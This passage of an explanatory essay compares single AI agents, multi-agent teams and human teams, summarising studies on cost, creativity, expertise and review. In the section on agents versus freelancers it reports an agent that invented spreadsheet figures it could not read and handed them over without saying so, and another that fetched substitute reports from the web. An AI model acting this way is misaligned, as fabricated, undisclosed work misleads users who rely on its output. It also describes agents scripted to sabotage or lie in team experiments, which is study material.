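It also considers them effective for checking work and separating permissions. According to KIberblick, the article recommends dividing work by the context each task needs rather than by subject. Independent lines of research make good divisions, as does a check that deliberately starts without prior knowledge.

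In a customer support example from the article, merging the agents made the system faster, but the main agent began answering a question about a delivery date without consulting the shipping specialist. An agent that chooses when to consult a specialist may choose wrongly. Anthropic therefore recommends merging one subagent at a time and running every test task more than once, since in one example a fault appeared in only one of two runs.

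### Stronger models and the lead of agent teams

If teams mainly make up for models' weaknesses, their advantage should shrink as models improve. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, tested this by running several published team designs on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and comparing the results with those in the original papers. MBPP is a set of short programming problems, and GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems. Self-Collaboration divides programming among an analyst, a coder and a tester. In Debate, several agents propose solutions and revise them.

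| Team and test | Original models: single → team | Gemini 2.0 Flash: single → team | Share of errors removed, original | Share of errors removed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, HumanEval | 67.0% → 87.7% | 90.2% → 93.2% | 63% | 31% |
| Self-Collaboration, MBPP | 52.2% → 68.2% | 79.6% → 80.8% | 33% | 6% |
| Debate, GSM8K | 77% → 85% | 93.8% → 94.6% | 35% | 13% |

The team's lead in percentage points had to shrink on HumanEval, because a team can't add twenty points to an agent that already scores 90%. The last two columns correct for this by showing the team's net reduction in errors as a share of the single agent's errors, $(m - s)/(100 - s)$, where $s$ is the single agent's score and $m$ is the team's. This share falls in all three rows, which supports the argument.

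But the first row uses the same low GPT-4 score that inflated MetaGPT's headline result. In Hong and colleagues' own measurements, GPT-4 scored 81.2% and MetaGPT 85.9%, so the team removed 25% of the errors, slightly less than it did with Gemini. In the second row, the team changed as well as the model. Gao and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original gain from Self-Collaboration, so they rewrote its prompts and removed the tester, which hadn't contributed meaningfully to accuracy.

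A task-by-task comparison also gives less support to the idea that the team's lead is steadily shrinking. In about 80% of cases, the team and the single agent either both succeeded or both failed. When Gao and colleagues moved from Gemini 1.5 Flash to the stronger 2.0 Flash, both arrangements solved more tasks, but the number that only the team solved stayed about the same, as did the number that only the single agent solved. The team's lead is the difference between these two numbers, so it can't have changed much. The study is decent evidence that the lead was small by 2025 on tests like these, but weaker evidence that it keeps shrinking with each new model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is itself old by now.

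The failures they examined by hand fit the complaints about handoffs. In one programming task, other agents gave the coder so many unusual cases to consider, such as strings made only of spaces, that its program failed. In a mathematics debate, one solver reached the correct answer, 55, but the summarising agent passed on only that the solvers disagreed. In the next round, the solver that had been correct changed its answer to 28.

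The exception was AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. The debating team solved 38.3% of the problems, compared with 25.0% for the single agent. But the team used about twenty times as many tokens, and Gao and colleagues didn't test the single agent with the same number, which it could have used to try each problem repeatedly, for example.

Because teams seemed worthwhile only on hard problems, Gao and colleagues combined a team with a single model. In the version they call routing, a model rates the difficulty of each request and sends only the hard ones to the team. On a mixture of GSM8K and AIME problems, routing was 2% more accurate than always using the team and cost half as much.

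In the other version, a cascade, the single agent tries first and the team takes over only if a check rejects the answer. If an attempt costs $C_S$ for the single agent and $C_M$ for the team, and the single agent solves a share $p$ of the tasks, the average cost is

$$C_S + (1-p)\,C_M$$

A cascade tries the single agent first and calls the team only if that agent fails. It uses fewer tokens than always using the team when $p > C_S/C_M$, where $p$ is the share of problems the single agent solves, and $C_S$ and $C_M$ are the token counts for the single agent and the team. On HumanEval the single agent used 517 tokens and the team 2,101 (in the paper's normalised count), so the cascade saves tokens if the single agent solves more than about a quarter of the problems. The single agent solved 90.2%, the team 93.3% and the cascade 94.5%, and the cascade used about a third of the team's tokens.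 Across seven tests the savings ranged from 3% to 88%.

These results assume a perfect check. For HumanEval the formula gives $517 + 0.098 \times 2{,}101 \approx 723$ tokens, and Gao and colleagues report 722. The other six tests match about as closely. That can happen only if the check sent the team almost exactly the tasks the single agent got wrong, rejected no right answers and used no tokens. Programming exercises come with tests that make such a check nearly possible, but the village hall's booking page has no such tests. The cascade also gets two attempts at each hard task. Finding out whether the second attempt needs a team would require letting the single agent try again after failing the same check.

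### Putting the roles inside the model

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Minds*, keep the idea of roles but remove the conversation between agents. Their method, Mixture of Roles, works on the numbers inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state $h$. Adding another list $v$, called a steering vector, changes how the model continues:

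$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\, v$$

The fraction scales $v$ to the length of $h$, so $\alpha$ alone sets the strength of the change. The researchers get a vector for "mathematician" by running the same questions with and without an instruction to act as a mathematician, then averaging the difference between the hidden states.

The method starts with vectors for seven roles, including mathematician, software engineer, sceptic and doctor, and adds mixtures of them to form a larger set. For each question, a small network called a router selects the few highest-scoring vectors and adds them together with different weights. The result goes into a middle layer of the model at the last token of the question, just before the model starts to answer. Training adjusts only the role vectors and the router, not the model itself. It first uses example answers, then rewards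 the router for combinations that lead to correct answers.

The tests covered general knowledge, mathematics and medicine, using two models with about eight billion parameters each. These are the average scores:

| Arrangement | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 65.92% | 69.72% |
| Role label in the prompt (average of seven) | 66.61% | 69.79% |
| Debate, an agent team | 68.64% | 71.60% |
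| AgentVerse, an agent team | 69.28% | 72.40% |
| Mixture of Roles | 69.32% | 71.48% |

Mixture of Roles scored almost the same as the best team on Llama and about a point lower on Qwen, using roughly a twentieth of the tokens that teams used on average. A plain role label had little effect on either model.

The comparison does not separate the effect of roles from the effect of training. Zeng and colleagues trained the vectors and router in Mixture of Roles, while the teams worked from written prompts. When the researchers tested the components separately, training the vectors helped more than choosing among the original, untrained ones. Much of the gain may therefore come from training rather than from combining roles such as mathematician and sceptic. The trained vectors also no longer correspond neatly to the named roles, and the researchers acknowledge that the vectors are hard to interpret,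 whereas people can at least read a team's messages.

The method needs access to a model's hidden states, so customers who can use a model only through a company's online service can't apply it. It also chooses one combination of roles per question and keeps it for the whole answer. A job like the booking page moves from planning to coding to testing, and the tests of the method included no jobs like that.

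## The case for a human team

Advocates of human teams argue that people know things nobody has written down, that colleagues with different careers notice different problems, and that an employee can refuse a task or propose a better one. They also point out that someone is accountable for the result. The drawbacks are wages, delays and the time people spend keeping one another informed.

### What people bring to a job

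Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person can use but can't easily put into words, such as an experienced tester's sense of where a form will break. Teams also rely on local facts that nobody has thought to record. For example, a village hall's caretaker may know that the Thursday choir always overruns by ten minutes, so a booking page that lets a yoga class start when the choir is due to finish will cause a clash.

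*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models can engage with tacit knowledge too. That is plausible for general craft, because testers have described their habits in many manuals and bug reports. But a model learns about the choir only if somebody mentions it, either unprompted or in reply to the right question. An outside contractor starts with the same gap, though she may visit the hall on a Thursday and hear the choir herself.

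Some evidence suggests that people with different experience notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9% of their points, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel picked out, but only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms.

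The AI reviewers also made correct criticisms that the people missed: 81.8% of their extra criticisms were right. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI reviewer hardly reduced the variety of the panel. The evidence therefore supports keeping several people on a panel but gives little reason to exclude AI. Variety also helps only if members' different views affect the final decision, and groups often overlook facts that only one member knows.

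The standing to refuse is harder to measure. A human planner can tell the hall manager that the page shouldn't show the public who has booked, or that a shared calendar would do the job for free. Agents can also object, and some check with the user before continuing. But a professional code or an employment contract may support an employee who refuses, and her manager has to deal with the refusal. If an agent refuses, its operator can rewrite the instructions or try another model.

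Accountability works partly because people have something to lose. An engineer who signs off the booking page risks her contract or reputation if it fails, so she has a reason to check it first. An agent has nothing comparable at stake, so responsibility falls on whoever deployed it. But in a human team, the planner, engineer and tester can still blame one another when two choirs turn up for the same hour. An organisation therefore has to name one person who answers for the whole job and give that person time to check the work. It can do the same when agents do the work.

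### Wages, delay and channels

A company pays its staff for meetings and waiting as well as for work. At Procter & Gamble, a large maker of household goods, new products start with small teams of research and commercial staff. Senior executives there told Dell'Acqua and colleagues that difficulty scheduling joint meetings and the cultural divide between the two departments could lower the quality of the work.

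The number of possible conversations grows faster than the team. In a team of $n$ people, each person can talk to $n-1$ others. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of channels is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If every pair of people needs to talk for half an hour a week to stay informed, each conversation uses one hour of working time, half an hour from each person.

| People | Channels | Working hours used per week | Hours per person |
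|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 15 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 66 | 66 | 5.5 |

Doubling a team from six people to twelve multiplies the communication channels between members by 4.4. The team of twelve spends more than 60 hours a week talking, equal to the working time of more than one and a half full-time employees on a 40-hour week.

Real teams avoid most of this because not everyone talks to everyone else. If all communication goes through a manager, 12 people need only 11 channels, but the manager becomes a bottleneck and may drop details, like an orchestrator. The formula also applies to agents that all message each other, although each message takes them only seconds.

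### Human teams and agents on creative problems

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared human teams with single agents and agent teams on the same six problems. Two were about society (plastic waste and educational inequality) and two about business (fragile supply chains and employees who quit). The other two were deliberately odd, so that they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. One described a pandemic that spreads when people say the word "sorry", and the other a discovery that singing in the shower for 20 minutes is healthy.

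The human participants were 462 people in 114 teams, 74 with three members and 40 with six. Each team had up to 12 minutes for each of three problems and submitted one idea per problem, which gave 341 valid ideas. Agent teams produced 4,541 ideas, and single agents produced 179.

The scoring went as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea, human or AI, as about 100 words of plain prose, so that style wouldn't reveal its origin.
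2. Five trained judges, who didn't know where an idea came from, rated its novelty and its usefulness on ten-point scales.
3. Hu and colleagues rescaled the ratings within each problem, so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1.
4. They multiplied novelty by usefulness to get the creativity score.

An idea halfway up both scales therefore scores 0.25. Human teams averaged 0.151. The table gives the models' averages. o3 is an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and "low" and "high" are settings for how much it reasons.

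| Model | Single agent | Best agent team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.253 | 0.298 |
| o3, low | 0.289 | 0.345 |
| o3, high | 0.306 | 0.345 |

A single agent's lead over the human teams was already 69% to 80% as large as that of the best agent teams. The comparison also slightly favours the agent teams, because Hu and colleagues picked the best of several team designs for each model after seeing the scores. Some designs scored below the single agent. For example, GPT-4.1 agents that produced and rated ideas without discussing them averaged 0.212.

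The human teams averaged 0.309 on novelty, against 0.532 for the agent teams. On usefulness they averaged 0.569 against 0.583, a difference that could be chance. The agents stayed far ahead after adding the two ratings instead of multiplying them, and also after comparing only the top 5% of ideas from each side, which averaged 0.37 for people and 0.53 for agents.

The result is strong evidence against people having a natural advantage in thinking up original answers to general questions, but it may not carry over to specialist work. Hu and colleagues recruited participants through university mailing lists and a business school's volunteer pool, without selecting for knowledge of supply chains or waste. Their average age was 28, 54% were students, and each received £15 for about an hour. The problems were short statements open to anyone, so participants had no customer to call and no local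 facts to discover, and 12 minutes was too short to test an idea. The judges rated a written paragraph, whereas an engineer's design has to work when built. A tie on judged usefulness doesn't show which side's designs would work more often.

Larger human teams did no better. Teams of three averaged 0.155 and teams of six averaged 0.142, again a difference that could be due to chance. At £15 per person and three ideas per team, each idea cost £15 from a team of three and £30 from a team of six. GPT-4.1 teams didn't improve with size either.

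### Agents against paid professionals

A fairer test of specialist work uses people who do it for a living. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 professionals through the freelance marketplace Upwork, after checking their portfolios and client ratings. Each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design went to three of these professionals. Four agent systems did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, the commercial agent Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Automatic checks measured success at several points in each task.

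On tasks that both the agents and the professionals completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The professionals charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the professionals'.

Some failures were hard to spot. One agent had to copy figures from photographed bills into a spreadsheet, a task the professionals found trivial. It couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered a finished file without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Another agent had trouble with the company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies. This did little harm because the reports were public, but doing the same with private files could put the wrong data into the result.

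The professionals sometimes did more than the instructions required. Two of the three who designed a company's web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent made a page for laptops only. The professionals also tended to reread the instructions partway through a long task. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may help people resolve ambiguities before acting, or may simply make up for limited memory.

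The difference between $24.79 and $2.39 leaves $22.40 per task for a person to check the agent's work. That is plenty for a quick look, but a person can catch invented numbers in a spreadsheet only by going back to the bills, which is most of the original job.

Wang and colleagues also found that professionals who chose to use AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those without AI, while those who had it do the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because of checking and debugging. These figures come from very few people, since about 12 of the 48 used AI tools and only about three of those handed over the whole task. Wang and colleagues also think that the people who handed it over may have been less skilled to begin with. The results were more promising for a data analysis on which Manus had got stuck looking for files. When a person found the files first, Manus finished the analysis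 correctly and took 68.7% less time than a person working alone.

Models have improved a great deal since this study, particularly at long tasks, so the quality gap it found in 2025 is probably smaller now. The study also compares agents with individual professionals, so it can't show whether a team of three would have done better than one freelancer, or by enough to justify three fees.

### Professionals working with AI

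Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested that last question, and added AI to it, in an experiment at Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. The published version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* analyses 791 employees, each randomly assigned to work alone or in a pair, and with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair consisted of a researcher and a commercial employee. Participants spent a day developing a proposal for a real problem in their own business unit, such as a new product or a new kind of packaging, and the best proposals went to the unit's leaders. Experts graded the proposals without knowing which condition each came from.

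The table gives quality in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores varied among people working alone without AI. If those scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 would lift an average proposal above roughly 64% of the proposals from that group.

| Arrangement | Gain in quality | Proposals in the top 10% | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% | 381 words |
| Pair | 0.24 | 9.5% | 412 words |
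| One person with GPT-4 | 0.37 | 7.7% | 886 words |
| Pair with GPT-4 | 0.39 | 15.0% | 925 words |

One person with GPT-4 did at least as well as a pair without it, for one salary instead of two. Among people with GPT-4, adding a colleague raised average quality by only 0.02. Pairs with GPT-4 reached the top 10% about twice as often as individuals with it, so the colleague may have mattered more for outstanding work, but the evidence for that difference is weaker.

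Proposals written with GPT-4 were also more than twice as long. Graders may have mistaken some of that extra detail for quality, and the experiment doesn't separate detail from quality.

The best result for human teams came earlier in the day, when participants wrote five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with GPT-4 and 20% for a random pick. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests several possible explanations, including that a model tends to agree with its user while a colleague argues back. The ideas chosen by the groups with GPT-4 were still better, because their five ideas were better on average.

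In this experiment, people using a chatbot still wrote the requests and decided what to submit, so it provides little evidence about agents working alone. Four of the working paper's authors listed Procter & Gamble email addresses, the company made gifts to Harvard Business School for the institute involved, and one author had previously been a paid consultant for the company. Random assignment and blind grading limit how much these ties could have affected the scores.

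### Are people more transparent?

An investigator can question the people who built the booking page and follow up on their answers. She can compare the planner's account with the engineer's and remind them both that lying has consequences. They can also tell her about things that no document records, such as a telephone call with the hall manager. These are real advantages over an incomplete trace when she is trying to reconstruct who did what.

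Their accounts of why they did it are less dependable. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave its position as a reason. When the experimenters asked whether position could have affected the choice, virtually all the shoppers denied it.

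Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about what causes such behaviour, so an outsider who applied the same theory would give much the same explanation. They accepted that people have private knowledge of other things, such as what they were paying attention to and what they intended.

So the planner can probably say whether she read the line about double bookings. If she adds that she left it out because the database would handle it, she may have worked out that reason afterwards. A planner agent's written reasoning can be unfaithful in the same way. The stockings experiment shows that a sincere explanation isn't proof, but it doesn't show how often this happens with deliberate decisions at work, where people may have discussed their reasons with colleagues at the time.

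Agents are easier to experiment on than people. A developer who has saved the text that the planner agent received can run it a hundred times with one sentence changed and count how often the rule disappears. A human planner can't repeat the task without remembering her first attempt. The advantage of a human planner is that a company can hold her responsible for her decision, even if neither of them ever finds out what caused it.

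### When people review what AI writes

Many organisations now combine the arrangements by having AI do the work and people approve it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this change at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the main program. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

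Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Over the last nine months of that period, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. To separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer with his or her own earlier output, and with colleagues in the same month. With some simplification of the notation, their preferred model is

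$$\log(y_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta_1 A_{it} + \beta_2 \log(1 + C_{i,t-1}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests that developer $i$ opened in month $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between developers, and $\delta_t$ accounts for anything that affected everybody that month, such as a holiday or the announcement. $A_{it}$ is 1 if the developer used an AI tool that month and 0 otherwise, $C_{i,t-1}$ is the total number of lines AI had written for that developer through the previous month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder.

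Starting to use AI raised developers' output by about 12%, and accumulated use brought it to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The effect of accumulated use is less certain, because more productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code. Developers chose when to start, and other statistical methods gave smaller effects, so it is more certain that AI raised output than by how much.

Human review didn't keep up with the company's pull requests. Their total number grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19%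 to 84%.

Because the total had tripled, the number of pull requests with a human comment still rose by about two thirds ($3.1 \times 21/39 \approx 1.67$). But the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number without human review was roughly nine times as high ($3.1 \times 32/11 \approx 9$).

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The company also gave AI nearly ideal conditions, with unlimited tool budgets and many new repositories, so other firms may see smaller gains in output.

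Human review also slowed the work. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

The change weakens accountability as well. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some may have read every line and had nothing to add, but the records don't show who did and who only clicked the button. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

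## Expertise: what a role adds and whether a team uses it

An agent team gains from expertise only if at least one agent is better at the specialist work and the others use what it contributes. A job title does little to make an agent better, while good instructions or a different underlying model can do much more. But when agents discuss a problem as equals, they often dilute the best one's contribution.

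### Job titles, procedures and tools

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, compared role labels with bound roles directly. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write programs that learn to predict one column of a dataset from the others, such as the number of stars in data from the review site Yelp. They then ran the programs and scored the predictions, so the model couldn't gain anything by merely sounding like a data scientist. The model and the five datasets stayed the same, and only the help that the model received changed:

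- A role label named a profession: data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer.
- A label with a plan also had the model write its own plan before the program.
- An expert procedure gave instructions based on how data scientists work.
- A data tool described each column, including its type and its missing values, but didn't suggest a method.

Every version also ran without a profession in the prompt, which separates the effect of the label from the effect of the help.

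For four of the datasets the measure was F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a program flags 50 village hall bookings as likely no-shows, 40 of them correctly, and misses another 40. Its precision $P$ is the share of flagged bookings that really were no-shows, 80%. Its recall $R$ is the share of all no-shows that it flagged, 50%. F1 is then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.615$$

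or 61.5 on a scale of 100. The formula pulls the result towards the lower of the two numbers, so a program can't score well by flagging every booking. The table gives the F1 scores, with a range where the four professions differed.

| Help given to GPT-4o-mini | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| Role label | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
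| Role label and own plan | 37.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 65.0–66.0 |
| Expert procedure, no label | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Expert procedure and label | 64.3–67.0 | 38.8–40.3 | 100.0 | 94.5–95.0 |
| Data tool, no label | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |
| Data tool and label | 62.0–78.6 | 18.7–32.7 | 38.9–41.0 | 64.6–65.7 |

The labels alone made practically no difference. On the WiFi data, the model scored exactly the same with each of the four professions as with none, which suggests that it wrote much the same program each time. The expert procedure raised F1 above 94 on Yelp and Volkert, with or without a label. A developer could therefore give the same procedure to a single agent as a skill.

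The procedure barely helped on EU-IT. The data tool helped on WiFi, had no effect on Yelp or Volkert, and lowered every score on EU-IT. Orogat and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a tool when it lacks information and a procedure when it lacks a method, and that neither can replace the other.

The perfect score on Yelp is suspicious because ratings are usually noisy. A column in the data may have revealed the answer, in which case the true benefit of the procedure is smaller. Each configuration also ran only once, so chance could explain why, when the data tool was used, the WiFi score was 78.6 with the "researcher" label and 62.0 with no label. The researchers warn that models that follow instructions better than GPT-4o-mini may respond differently.

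Even so, the result suggests that ChatDev's role descriptions helped because of the working instructions in them, not the job titles.

### Expert personas

Other researchers have studied role labels as "expert personas", and some found a benefit. *Principled Personas* (2025) covers 27 tasks in factual knowledge, mathematics and symbolic reasoning. Its expert personas ranged from broad to very narrow, for example an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilisation. They usually helped or made no significant difference. The study also tried personas with only an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, and these could lower a model's score by almost 30 percentage points.

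*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that even relevant personas can lower accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, every version of the expert persona lowered accuracy, and the shortest lowered it least. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers another model normally grades out of ten, long expert personas raised the score in five of eight categories. The largest gain was 0.65 points, for extracting information from a text.

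The paper suggests that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. This is only a possible explanation, but it fits the different results on the two tests. A persona adds no facts, so it can't help much when the model lacks the knowledge to answer an exam question. It can change how an answer is organised and worded, which affects scores on MT-Bench but not on MMLU. A persona may therefore be useful when the user wants a certain style, but a higher grade for a specialist-sounding answer is weak evidence of expertise.

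Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of assigned roles in whole teams. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. One prompt told the agents to form teams. Another specified which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference. But the games were bad under every prompt, with confusing interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players, so the test was unlikely to detect a modest benefit from roles.

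### When the team knows who its expert is

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team real expertise and tested whether the others would follow it. They used two exercises from research on human groups. In one, a crew has crash-landed on the moon and must rank 15 items by importance for survival. In the other, the crew is adrift after a fire on a yacht. One agent received NASA or US Coast Guard specialists' reasoning about each item. Four agents then discussed the ranking for four rounds and voted.

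The score was the total distance from the specialists' ranking, so ranking an item third when it belongs first adds two points of error. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or a mixture of both. Some teams were not told which agent was the expert. In others, the prompt named the expert, and the researchers had tuned the wording to make the other agents defer to that expert.

On the moon exercise, the teams' error was 78.7% higher than that of the expert working alone when the prompt didn't name the expert, and 81.8% higher when it did. On the sea exercise, the figures were 55.6% and 58.6%. The differences between naming and not naming the expert are well within measurement uncertainty, so naming the expert had no detectable effect. The teams did match or beat their average member.

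The transcripts suggest a reason. In one moon discussion, the other agents wanted to move a portable heating unit up the list because of the extreme temperatures. The expert refused, explaining that the crew would land on the sunlit side and that spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent praised both sides and proposed eighth place as a compromise.

Pappu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to classify such statements across the conversations, and two people who checked a sample agreed with it 94% of the time. On the moon exercise, teams that compromised more fell further short of their expert (a correlation of 0.55), while teams whose members deferred more came closer. The yacht exercise showed the same tendency, but not strongly enough to rule out chance. These correlations don't show that compromise caused the errors, because agents may have compromised more when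 the expert gave a poor explanation.

Larger teams did worse relative to their expert. Simple averaging would have this effect. Suppose that $n$ agents get equal weight, the expert is right, and the other $n-1$ all make the same error $e$. The average is then wrong by

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,e$$

That is half of $e$ in a team of two, three quarters in a team of four and seven eighths in a team of eight. This is only a rough model of what happened, because the agents voted instead of averaging. But Pappu and colleagues found the decline across these three team sizes in all their psychology exercises, whether or not the prompt named the expert.

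Equal weighting also limits the damage from a bad member. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's results were barely worse. They think the same tendency to compromise explains both findings. They also suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages this tendency, but they didn't compare the models with versions that lacked such training.

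A saboteur is more dangerous when the other agents depend on it for facts. A team can outvote one bad opinion about survival equipment, but it has to recognise a false report before it can discount it. Anthropic had one agent make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while that of Mythos 5, a more capable model, stayed near 85%.

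### How large the shortfall is

Pappu and colleagues also built teams from different models, some as strong as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and gave them 100 questions from each of five standard tests. The expertise in these teams came from the models' training. The researchers defined the expert as the model that did best on a given question, so the expert could change with every question.

| Test | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member correct |
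|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

The paper's best-known result is that teams fell short of their experts by 6.3% to 41.1%. The shortfall is $(A-T)/A$, where $A$ is the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly and $T$ is the team's score. For Humanity's Last Exam, this is $(47.5-28)/47.5$, or 41.1%.

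The abstract gives the 41.1% figure for teams that knew who the expert was, but the calculation uses teams that didn't. For the teams that knew, the same formula gives roughly 4% to 24%. The standard of comparison is also very demanding, because it counts a question as correct if any member answered it correctly, even by a lucky guess. If four agents guess independently and at random on a question with four options, the chance that at least one is correct is $1 - 0.75^4 \approx 68\%$.

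The best single model is a more practical comparison, since a developer could use it alone. Without a named expert, the teams came within two points of that model on four tests and scored about ten points lower in mathematics. With a named expert, they beat it on four of the five. Naming the expert can therefore help a team, but the researchers needed the correct answers to identify the expert. A developer would need another method, such as recording which model has done well on similar questions.

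Discussion helped the teams, but generally not enough to make them better than their strongest member. Without a named expert, the teams still scored higher than a plain majority vote on all five tests, including 28% compared with 14% on Humanity's Last Exam.

Pappu and colleagues contrast this with human teams, which matched their expert in earlier psychology experiments once they knew who the expert was. Pappu and colleagues didn't test people and agents side by side, and the agents in the survival exercises used small models that are now old.

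### Facts that only one member has

Teams face a different problem when each member knows only part of the answer. Psychologists study this with a hidden-profile test, in which the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong choice. The test goes back to Garold Stasser and William Titus's 1985 study of how groups pool information that only some members have.

Suppose that four members of the village hall's committee must choose between two booking programs, A and B, and that every fact is equally important. All four know that A is cheap and that it looks good. Each also knows one advantage of B that the others don't:

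- One knows that B prevents double bookings.
- Another knows that it works on phones.
- Another knows that it handles refunds.
- The last knows that it can reserve the same hour every week for the choir.

Each person sees two points for A and one for B, so if they voted immediately, they would all choose A. Together, they have four points for B and two for A. They can find the better program only by sharing what they know and taking what the others share seriously.

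In the discussion, the committee is more likely to hear a fact that several members know than one that only a single member knows. Suppose each member has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact that he or she knows. Four members know A's price, so the chance that at least one of them mentions it is $1 - 0.6^4$, or about 87%. Only one member knows about refunds, so the chance that they come up is 40%. A member who is alone in his or her initial view may also decide not to argue for it.

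Anthropic ran hidden-profile tests in which groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, in situations such as hiring, investment and buying property, and then voted. It ran 400 episodes for each model. A majority voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 agents, and in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent that held all the facts chose correctly in nearly 100% of episodes.

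The weaker models score about as low as random voting would. If four agents each flip a coin, a given option gets at least three of the four votes in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. The models could weigh the evidence, since they succeeded when one agent had all of it, but they failed to combine it when it was split between agents. Anthropic sees the same pattern in research on people, who settle on what everybody already knows and either don't volunteer the facts only they have or stop defending them once a consensus has formed.

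Groups of Mythos 5 agents overcame most of this limit, which shows that it isn't fixed for agent teams, but they still did worse than the single agent. Where all the facts fit into one context window and no rule prevents one agent from seeing them, the simplest remedy is to give them all to one agent. A shared pool of documents, like MetaGPT's, gives a team some of the same benefit, as long as the agents write down the decisive facts.

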